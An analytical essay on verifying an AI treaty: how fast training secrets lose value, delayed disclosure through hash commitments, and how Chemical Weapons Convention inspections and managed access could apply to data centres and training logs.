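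The critic's third objection is that the plan would let governments monitor most of what passes through AI models, including customers' work. The critic says only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide could serve consumers with a firm promise to keep no records, compared with up to 100 billion with no such promise, a ratio of one to a million. The author replied that the plan would still work with a much larger private share. If so, negotiators could drop the monitoring of customers, whereas publishing algorithms is central to the plan.

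## How delay lowers the cost of disclosure

A developer that publishes a training method as soon as it discovers it gives rivals the method's full value. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) found that participants set about 2.3 times as many new records in periods when they could see the best solutions so far as in periods when they could not. If the developer waits until rivals have caught up, disclosure gives them little they don't already have.

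A simple model treats the value of a secret like a radioactive material:

V(t) = V₀ × 2^(−t/h)

V₀ is what the secret is worth to a rival today, t is the delay, and h is the half-life. With a half-life of six months, a secret worth $200 million today is worth $100 million after six months and $50 million after a year.

The formula describes a large collection of secrets better than a single one. One secret may keep most of its value until a rival discovers it, then lose nearly all of that value. If rivals have the same chance each month of discovering any secret that remains, the collection's total value follows the formula's curve, and the average secret lasts about 1.44 half-lives.

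Secrets also lose value at different rates. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, say that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks, while others may stay valuable for years. Suppose a log contains two secrets worth $100 million each, one with a half-life of three months and the other with a half-life of two years. After a year they are worth $6 million and $71 million. A second year of delay would reduce the total only from $77 million to $50 million. It would be better to find the secret that loses value slowly and withhold it separately.

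### How fast frontier methods spread

Nobody has measured the half-life directly. The best available evidence is how long open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, take to match the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, matched each open model with the first public closed model to reach its score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

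Other estimates are somewhat longer. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, up from three in its earlier estimate. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which developers cannot practise on.

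*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates that a frontier model loses market share in its first year at a rate that implies a half-life of about three months. The compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, a figure that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also cite, so a rival that steals weights saves half as much compute if it steals them eight months later.

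The table converts lags into half-lives by treating the lag as the average lifetime of a secret and dividing by 1.44.

| Evidence | Finding | Implied half-life |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka: leading open model | 93 days behind | 2 months |
| Epoch AI: average in 2026 | 4 months behind | 3 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*: private tests | 8–10 months behind | 6–7 months |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | Loss of market share | 3 months |
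| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues | Compute for equal performance | 8 months |

A year's delay would leave 2% of a secret's value at the shortest of these half-lives and 35% at the longest.

The lags probably understate how long secrets last. Raschka notes that closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A developer can also match a closed model by training an open one on its answers, without learning how the closed model works. Data mixtures seem to stay secret especially long, since Mozilla found that none of sixteen notable open releases included its data recipe. Six months is therefore a reasonable assumption for how long training methods stay secret, but probably too short for data.

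Reasoning models show how much a secret's lifespan depends on whether rivals know that the idea works. Buck writes in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that OpenAI had an early version of its o1 model by November 2023 and kept it secret for ten months. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, 130 days after o1 came out. The secret lasted about 14 months, but only about four after the public could see the results. A treaty report that revealed a sudden jump in capability could likewise prompt rivals to search for the method, even if the method itself stayed secret.

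### If AI speeds up research

If AI doubled the pace of research everywhere, rivals would rediscover methods sooner. A half-life of six months might fall to three, and a six-month delay would protect a secret as well as a one-year delay does now. AI may also help rivals work out secrets from public information. A trade secrets lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics* (2026) thinks this could end legal protection for whole categories of secrets, such as customer lists.

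If one developer is far ahead, its old training logs could stay valuable for longer even as the field moves faster. Buck estimates that an insider's knowledge currently gives someone working on AI safety about two and a half months of foresight. But if a company's own AI systems greatly speed up its research, Buck expects it to face less pressure to release models, so outsiders would learn about them later. Its rivals might also lack the systems they need to catch up.

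### Secrets that time does not devalue

Delaying disclosure does little to protect a developer that trained on pirated books. In the United States, a copyright owner has three years to sue, but many courts count from when the owner discovered the copying or should have discovered it. A data manifest opened after two years could therefore still lead to a lawsuit.

Customers' data stay sensitive for different lengths of time. A merger plan loses its sensitivity when the companies announce the deal, but a patient's medical history may remain sensitive for life. A treaty should exclude customers' data from delayed disclosures, because the prover has no right to decide when other people's data are no longer sensitive.

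A weakness in a site's defences stays useful to an attacker until the operator repairs it. Revealing a repair too early can also be dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the open model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Disclosure of a weakness should therefore wait until it is repaired, however long that takes.

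Old weights lose commercial value but keep their abilities. If a model can help someone make a pathogen today, it will still be able to next year, and better prompting or further training could make it more helpful. The extra danger from a leak falls only when equally capable models become public. Open models lag closed ones by only a short time, which suggests that this often happens quickly, but it may take longer or not happen if developers remove dangerous abilities before releasing weights.

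### Committing now and opening later

A dishonest prover could use the delay to rewrite its records, unless it has to deposit a cryptographic commitment to them first. For a training log, the procedure could be:

1. Each day the prover adds a random string to every new log entry and hashes the result.
2. It hashes these hashes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains.
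3. It deposits that hash with the verifier and a neutral agency, which both record the date.
4. After the agreed delay, the verifier picks entries at random.
5. The prover opens them and supplies the few other hashes needed to connect each entry to the deposited one.

In a log of a million entries, proving that one entry belongs to the log takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Because the prover can reveal each entry separately, the treaty can set different delays for disclosing compute figures, learning rates and data sources.

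*OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking outsourced model training, uses commitments of this kind. It does not keep data private during a dispute, which would matter less if the data were already a year old.

The prover could deposit an encrypted copy of the log instead of a hash, but a rival might keep the copy and decrypt it years later. Cankaya avoids this risk by not letting confidential records leave the monitored site, even encrypted, so the prover has to store everything itself. Cankaya and colleagues note that a chatbot service may add about 200 bytes of packaging to each token it sends. At a trillion tokens a day, the packaging would take up 73 petabytes a year before compression.

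A prover with something to hide could claim that its disks had failed. The treaty would have to require backups and treat a missing record as a violation. A state could also leave the treaty shortly before it had to open an incriminating log, so its duty to open old records should continue after it leaves.

A cheater can still commit to a false record, but must do so before knowing what evidence the verifier will have when the log is opened. In the meantime, an employee might come forward, or researchers might find a better way to detect invented training histories, and the cheater cannot change the record to account for either.

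### When the evidence comes too late

A verifier that waits for a secret to lose value may discover a violation only after the forbidden model is in use. To prevent this, the parties need:

time until the violation is recorded + delay + time to examine the record + time to respond < time until cheating pays

Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10^26 FLOP, and a state secretly uses 100,000 chips for a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP. At the speeds in the earlier examples, the run passes the cap after about a month and finishes after three. Testing the model and putting it to use takes another month, so the state benefits from cheating only after four months. The verifier needs a month to examine the log, and the other governments need a month to respond.

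The delay must therefore be less than one month (4 − 1 − 1 − 1). But the same rule applies to compliant developers' logs, and one of these developers has a method worth $200 million with a half-life of six months. The developer wants a one-year delay, by the end of which the method will have lost three-quarters of its value. After only one month, it would still be worth $178 million. If the treaty allows the full year, the verifier will find the violation in month 14, after the cheater has used the forbidden model for ten months.

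No delay satisfies both sides unless the half-life is under two weeks, far shorter than any of the estimates above. Faster research would not necessarily help. It might shorten the half-life, but it would also let a cheater benefit sooner, and governments would still need time to agree on a response.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives an illustrative scenario of a mutual pause in frontier development. The follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to overtake a leader that stopped. Overtaking takes longer than the six-month gap because the follower has less to copy as it gets closer. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a follower that starts cheating after a year needs only 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years needs only 5.7. A promise to detect cheating within ten months would therefore be good enough at the start of the pause but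 too slow a year later.

Gan also estimates that the verifier needs at least 6.9 months for monitoring to be worthwhile. With less time, it would have to monitor so intensively to deter cheating that monitoring would cost more than the countries gain from cooperating. If all the evidence arrived after a fixed delay, the longest workable delay would be the catch-up time minus 6.9 months.

| When cheating starts | Catch-up time | Longest tolerable delay | Value left in a secret with a six-month half-life |
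|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the pause | 12 months | 5.1 months | 55% |
| After one year | 8.6 months | 1.7 months | 82% |
| After two years | 5.7 months | None | 100% |

These figures depend on assumed payoffs. Gan counts the cost of monitoring but not the harm from exposed secrets. Including that harm would make cooperation harder to sustain. On the other hand, in the model, being overtaken during the pause is decisive, even though a leader that waits for the scheduled restart in the same scenario still reaches the most advanced level of AI first.

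*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds a similar problem in a model of two competing firms. If each firm can hide its latest capabilities for a fixed time, a longer delay lets a cheater build a bigger lead before its rival can respond, which makes mutual restraint harder to sustain.

Late evidence can still deter some cheating. Cankaya points out that cheating is not worthwhile when the chance of detection times the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. A log that will certainly open in a year could make detection very likely. This may stop a company from slightly exceeding a cap, because it can still be fined when the log opens. It is much less likely to stop a state that expects the forbidden model to make it too powerful to punish.

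The treaty could reduce the conflict by setting a separate delay for each part of the record. In the example, the prover could report every week whether any run had passed the cap, and keep its methods and data sources sealed for a year. The verifier could later use the sealed log to check whether the weekly reports were honest. Since a cheater could lie in the meantime, the verifier would also need prompt independent evidence, such as the daily alarm from a sealed power meter.

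## Routine checks and inspections on suspicion

A developer might accept a sealed power meter year-round but let inspectors read the developer's code only if they had good reason to suspect a violation. Older treaties combine routine checks, which imply no accusation, with rarer and more intrusive inspections prompted by suspicion. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has detailed rules for both.

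### Routine visits to chemical plants

Many chemicals used in weapons also have peaceful uses, so member states must declare parts of their chemical industry. *Activities Not Prohibited Under This Convention in Accordance with Article VI*, a part of the treaty reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, contains the rules for ordinary plants. A state lists each site that made more than 200 tonnes of certain organic chemicals in the previous year, with its owner, address and main activities. The state reports production only in broad bands of under 1,000 tonnes, 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, or over 10,000 tonnes.

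The OPCW, which carries out the convention's inspections, then picks sites by a weighted random draw. A site can receive at most two of these visits a year. The annual limit for a country is three visits plus 5% of its number of declared sites, or 20 visits, whichever is lower. A country with 100 declared sites could therefore receive up to eight visits a year. At that rate, an average site would have about an 8% chance of a visit each year and a 57% chance of at least one over ten years.

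Inspectors give 120 hours' notice and stay for up to 24 hours. They check that the site matches its declaration and look for the most tightly controlled chemicals. They see the plant's records only if both sides agree that this would help.

Plants that handle more dangerous chemicals get less warning of an inspection. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2021), which applies the rules to American companies, lists 24 hours for the most tightly controlled group of chemicals and 48 hours for the next group. It also describes facility agreements, which set the inspection procedures for a site in advance. The company can help prepare for the negotiations and comment on the draft. An AI developer could use such an agreement to settle, before any inspector arrived, which racks would stay covered.

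### Challenge inspections

A challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection that one state requests because it suspects another of a violation. It can take place anywhere under the suspected state's control, and the Center for Nonproliferation Studies notes that this includes undeclared sites.

The requesting state must explain its concern and supply the information behind it, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection. Three-quarters of its members, or 31, must agree that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty, and neither state in the dispute may vote. A few allies therefore could not protect a suspected state.

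The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets this timetable:

| Deadline | What happens |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before the team reaches the country | The suspected state learns which site the team will inspect |
| 12 hours after arrival | The state starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 hours after arrival | The state accepts the proposed boundary or offers a different one that includes all of it |
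| 36 hours after arrival | The team reaches the site and starts watching the exits |
| 108 hours after arrival | The team enters |

A state that uses every delay can keep inspectors out for 120 hours after the notice. This is as long as the warning for a routine visit to an ordinary plant, but here someone records what leaves the site for most of that time. Declared industrial sites must open within 39 hours (12 hours' notice, 24 hours to reach the site and a briefing of up to three hours). Once inside, the team has 84 hours unless the state agrees to more.

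Nobody on the inspection team may be a national of the requesting state or the inspected state. The requesting state can propose an observer, who may contact its embassy throughout the inspection. The inspected state can refuse the observer, but the final report will record the refusal.

### Managed access

Managed access is a set of rules that let the inspected state hide unrelated secrets while still answering the inspectors' question. Under the convention it works roughly as follows:

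1. At the briefing, the state points out equipment, documents and areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the suspicion.
2. The inspectors draw up a plan that starts with the least intrusive methods they think will work.
3. The two sides negotiate access to each place. The state may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals are present.
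4. The state may ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings, or of rooms within a sensitive building, instead of seeing them all. In exceptional cases it may admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.
5. For anything the inspectors can't fully examine, the state must make every reasonable effort to show that it has nothing to do with the suspected violation. It might lift part of a cover or let them look into a room from the doorway.
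6. The inspectors discard irrelevant material, and the state can ask them to keep confidential details out of the circulated report. The report also assesses how well the state cooperated.

Without the duty in step 5, a state could cover a weapon and claim to be protecting a trade secret. The treaty lets a state protect its national security but forbids it from using that right to conceal a violation.

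Choosing which rooms to inspect at random can keep most of a building closed. If 4 of its 40 rooms contain evidence and the inspectors choose 10, they have a 70% chance of entering at least one of the four, and the 30 rooms they don't enter expose nothing.

### Complementary access to nuclear sites

The IAEA has a milder tool, called complementary access. Under the Additional Protocol, it can request access to places outside its ordinary inspections, so no state has to accuse another. Under the US *Code of Federal Regulations*, the agency must give at least 24 hours' notice, which US officials can use to help the owner identify national security information and export-controlled technology on the site. Under another part of these rules, *Complementary access*, the agency can visit any location in the US declaration but needs the government's agreement to visit others in the country.

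Inspectors can also wipe surfaces and send the samples to a laboratory, which may find traces of undeclared nuclear material (Congressional Research Service, *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*). A deleted training run leaves no comparable physical residue on the servers, so AI inspectors would need the operator to create reliable evidence beforehand.

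### Why nobody has used the challenge inspection

By July 2025, no state had requested a challenge inspection or used the convention's separate procedure for investigating alleged chemical weapons use, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The OPCW's director-general explained that negotiators designed both tools for a different security environment. States with concerns about particular incidents instead asked for specially arranged missions, including in Syria, Iraq, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

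This preference has held even after very serious accusations. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) discusses the April 2018 attack on the Syrian town of Douma, which killed about 43 people, and calls requesting a challenge inspection "uncharted territory". In November 2026 Russia was seeking an OPCW visit to examine its claim that Ukraine had used toxic substances. The Russian state media report *莫斯科正在與禁化武組織積極開展合作以調查烏方使用有毒物質的情況* (Sputnik, 2026) says Moscow had asked for technical assistance, which brings experts to the country that invites them.

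The treaty's rules may also discourage states from requesting challenge inspections, since the requesting state has to make a formal accusation and reveal some of what it knows. If the inspectors find nothing, the Executive Council will consider whether the state abused its right and should pay some of the cost.

### Three levels for AI

An AI treaty could add random checks between continuous monitoring and inspections on suspicion.

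| When | Measures |
|---|---|
| Continuously | Chip location signals; sealed site meters; weekly statements that no run has passed the cap; hashes of logs and network traffic; fingerprints of deployed models |
| By random selection | Serial-number checks; replays that the operator runs; log entries needed to calculate compute; short site visits |
| Only after a trigger | Opening stored chip readings; replay in a jointly guarded room; interviews about a particular run; searches of code; supervised tests on weights |

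The continuous measures expose little at each reading and produce records that the other levels can use in their checks. For example, inspectors can trust last month's log only if someone collected its hashes at the time. Random selection suits measures that expose a little more each time, because most records and sites are not inspected.

Wasil and colleagues list interviews, audits of training records and possible code reviews as ways to inspect an AI developer. These mostly belong in the third row because an inspector can remember a short secret. An automated audit that releases only a fixed answer would be an exception, and the parties could run it at random.

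A compute cap and an inference-only rule would need all three levels. The rule that a deployed model must be the tested one would seldom need the third, because fingerprints and occasional replays can check most of it.

### What could trigger an inspection

| Trigger | Possible innocent explanation | Mild second check |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated alarms from a sealed meter | A new kind of permitted work | The operator replays a sample of records from that period |
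| Much more power use than the declared chips need | Faulty cooling or other equipment | A count of chips in random racks |
| A log entry that is missing or doesn't match its hash | A failed disk | The backup copy |
| Chips that stop answering location signals | Repairs or a network fault | Inspectors look at those chips and their serial numbers |
| A whistleblower's report of a hidden run | A misunderstanding | An automated search of the log for the dates in the report |
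| An undeclared building with heavy cooling | Another energy-intensive business | Electricity records and a brief visit |

A surprisingly capable model would be a poor reason on its own to inspect its developer. The developer may have exceeded the cap but may equally have better methods, so inspections on this basis would subject the most efficient developers to the most scrutiny.

The treaty should also make refusing a routine check a trigger for an inspection on suspicion. Otherwise a developer with something to hide could avoid closer inspection by refusing routine checks.

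### The false-alarm problem

Kimpson's test had a false-alarm rate of one per chip every 8.8 hours. At that rate, a site with 100,000 monitored chips would produce about 11,400 false alarms an hour, or about 950,000 during an 84-hour inspection.

The real rate could be lower or much higher. Kimpson's monitor raised no alarm while the chip was answering requests, but that part of the test was too short to rule out a rate as high as 6.3 alarms an hour per chip. At that rate, a busy site would produce 630,000 alarms an hour.

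An inspectorate therefore can't respond to individual chips. It can pool their alarms, because a large training run involves many chips at once, while random errors are scattered. Suppose a device monitors 200 randomly chosen chips and notifies the verifier only if at least six start an alarm in the same minute. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, the expected number per minute is:

200 ÷ (8.8 × 60) ≈ 0.38

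If the errors are independent, six or more will coincide about once every eight months. Without pooling, the same 200 chips would produce 23 alarms an hour. A forbidden run on 10,000 of the site's 100,000 chips would involve about 20 of the monitored ones. The device would almost certainly detect that run if the monitor works as well as it did in Kimpson's test.

However, errors are not always independent. If the operator introduces a new type of model without declaring it, every chip that runs it may set off an alarm. Pooling makes this mistake look more like a violation. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which requires inspectors to investigate but does not establish that anyone broke the rules.

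Even a good pooled alarm would usually be wrong if violations are rare. Suppose 100 sites have sealed power meters, and each meter gives a false alarm on 0.1% of days. That makes about 36 false alarms a year across all the sites. If one violation occurs each year and the meters catch it, only about one alarm in 37 is genuine.

Suppose every alarm leads to a second check that catches the violation and wrongly flags 1% of compliant sites. False alarms fall from 36 to about 0.4 a year, and about 7 in 10 of the remaining cases are genuine. An inspection is therefore far easier to justify after the second check than after the first.

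The second check must not share the first one's weaknesses. The same unusual workload would produce a misleading reading on another power meter, so a second meter would add little. Replaying recorded work is better because it relies on different evidence, and it exposes little sensitive information if the operator runs the replay.

### From a question to an inspection

Baker and colleagues propose that a verifier with ambiguous evidence first ask for clarification, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts from both sides. The verifier could then check the suspicious site more often, for example by sampling more chips or records. These extra checks take up the operator's time, which gives the operator a reason to declare its work carefully.

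If doubts remained, the two sides could let the automated tests release more information. They could then let people examine the records, starting with the developer's own employees and ending with the verifier reading code. In extreme cases, the verifier could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation. Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties, so that a state can't commit a large violation through many small, ambiguous ones.

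The Chemical Weapons Convention suggests how long this might take. A state has up to ten days to answer a request for clarification. Inspectors carrying out a challenge inspection could then take five days to gain access to the site and spend three and a half days inside, and they must submit a preliminary report within three days of returning to their office. The total of about three weeks, plus travel, would fit the month allowed for examining evidence in the earlier example of a secret training run, but only if the alarm came promptly. The convention also lets a state skip the clarification stage when the matter is too urgent to wait.

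### Managed access for computers

In a server hall, inspectors need to count chips, follow cables, and check meters and seals. They don't need to see customers' names, custom circuit boards, or the screens that show what each machine is doing, so the operator could cover these. Inspectors could choose at random which racks to open.

Suppose one room belongs to a defence ministry that won't let anyone in. The operator could offer other proof:

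- an inspection of the cables, to show that no fast link connects the room to other chips
- a meter on the room's electricity supply

If each busy chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling, a supply that never exceeds 2.8 megawatts can run about 2,000 chips at full load. At the speeds used in earlier examples, these chips would need about 19 months at full utilisation to reach a cap of 10^26 FLOP. More efficient chips would reach it sooner, so the parties would have to set the power limit low enough to leave a margin.

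A code repository is harder to inspect because the evidence is inside the computer. Logging off the computer, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, would protect the secrets but also keep inspectors from seeing the evidence. A sealed machine could instead search the files for answers to agreed questions. If it found a suspicious passage, one inspector from a neutral country might read those lines and their immediate context in a guarded room. This would still expose the passage, but not the rest of the repository.

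To check a model's weights, inspectors could check the file's fingerprint, or run agreed tests on the developer's machines and take away only a pass or fail result. This is like a chemical test that shows only whether a banned substance is present. If the developer refused to run the tests, it would have to offer another way to resolve the suspicion, such as a replay that linked the disputed answers to an approved model.

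### Evidence that disappears in minutes

Twelve hours' notice is enough time to stop a training run and delete its files, though it may be too short to clean a chemical plant thoroughly. Watching the exits would not help much either, because the Chemical Weapons Convention exempts people and their personal cars from searches when they leave. Under the same rule, someone could carry a model's weights out on a memory card.

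The best reply is to base an inspection on earlier records instead of on what the chips are doing when the team arrives. If the verifier already holds hashes of the log, an operator who deletes entries can't convincingly replace them, and the gap would be a violation. Network taps and sealed meters would provide records the operator's staff could not edit.

This protection is weakest at a secret site, which would have no taps or hashed logs. However, large numbers of chips are much harder to remove than files. If the treaty required states to declare every large group of chips, inspectors who found an undeclared group would not have to prove what it had computed.

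### Requests as a form of espionage

A state could invent a suspicion to get its experts into a rival's data centre. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) traces this fear to the 1963 negotiations on a nuclear test ban. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven inspections a year, while the Soviet Union offered three. They failed to agree on the number, among other things, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

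Daley calls both figures political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. Their value also depends on how many events need explaining. Suppose a country has ten unexplained events a year, one of them a real violation, and inspectors choose which to visit at random. Three visits have a 30% chance of finding the violation, and seven have a 70% chance. If better second checks reduced the ten events to four, three visits would have a 75% chance. Reducing false alarms could therefore make fewer inspections acceptable.

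The convention's financial penalty for abusive requests would be a weak deterrent in AI. If an inspection cost $1 million and might reveal a method worth $200 million, a dishonest state would gladly pay. Losing the right to make its next few requests would deter it more. The rules on who may join the team and what it may keep would also reduce the gain from a false request, but the requesting state's observer would weaken this protection. An AI treaty could exclude observers from rooms where they might see code or test results.

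A treaty between only two states has no council of other members to reject an abusive inspection request. The parties would have to rely on a neutral panel or accept a fixed number of inspections that neither could block.

Daley also warns that a state will consider what a rival might infer from stored readings with future tools, and will then restrict access. This leaves the rival more uncertain, so it demands more access. As a remedy, Daley proposes "filterability", meaning that a monitoring system should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected state confirm what the verifier collected and kept. It is still a conjecture that this can work against a determined state.

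### A right that nobody uses

The lack of challenge inspections since 1997 doesn't show whether the threat of one deters cheating. States may have complied because they feared an inspection, or cheated because they expected nobody to ask for one. Syria is a troubling case because it joined the convention in 2013, yet the OPCW was still planning for the destruction of any undeclared stockpiles its teams might find there (OPCW, 2025).

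Disuse may also leave states less prepared for challenge inspections. OPCW inspectors train for them every year, but in May 2025, 51 of the 193 member states had not told the organisation where a team should enter the country, and 107 had not supplied information on radio frequencies. An AI treaty should settle such practical matters, including visas, before it takes effect, because a secret training run could finish while officials were still negotiating them.

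Random visits would keep inspectors in practice without anyone having to make an accusation. The treaty could also let a neutral agency start its own inquiries, as the IAEA does with complementary access, or give each side a few visits a year that need no stated reason. These measures would expose some sensitive information even when nobody suspected a violation. The benefit probably justifies that exposure for checks of chip counts and wiring, but not for checks of code, where a single visit can reveal a valuable method.

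### The United States and China

The United States and China have no agreement that provides for any of these inspections. Their officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the affirmation included no way to check compliance.

Present arrangements allow the American and Chinese governments to discuss AI and raise incidents with each other. They could use these contacts to request clarification, the first response that Baker and colleagues propose. But the arrangements don't commit either government to answer within a fixed time, declare its chips, preserve training logs or admit inspectors. If either suspected a secret run in the other's country, it could ask about it but would have to rely on its own intelligence to test the answer.

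Daley imagines a more demanding arrangement, in which both countries declare large training runs in advance and a joint technical body compares their records with chip inventories. The body could request managed access if the evidence suggested a violation, and a rapid challenge process would aim to settle the matter before the run finished. Daley expects the arrangement to appeal only if both countries value being warned about each other's progress. A country that thought a small lead could become permanent would have little reason to join.

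The two countries could begin testing the equipment before they agree on a treaty. Daley points to the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI develops too quickly for a programme that long, so Daley suggests short rounds of testing, perhaps starting with separate national exercises or unofficial ones. Each round would measure what a system detects, what it leaks and how quickly it gives warning.
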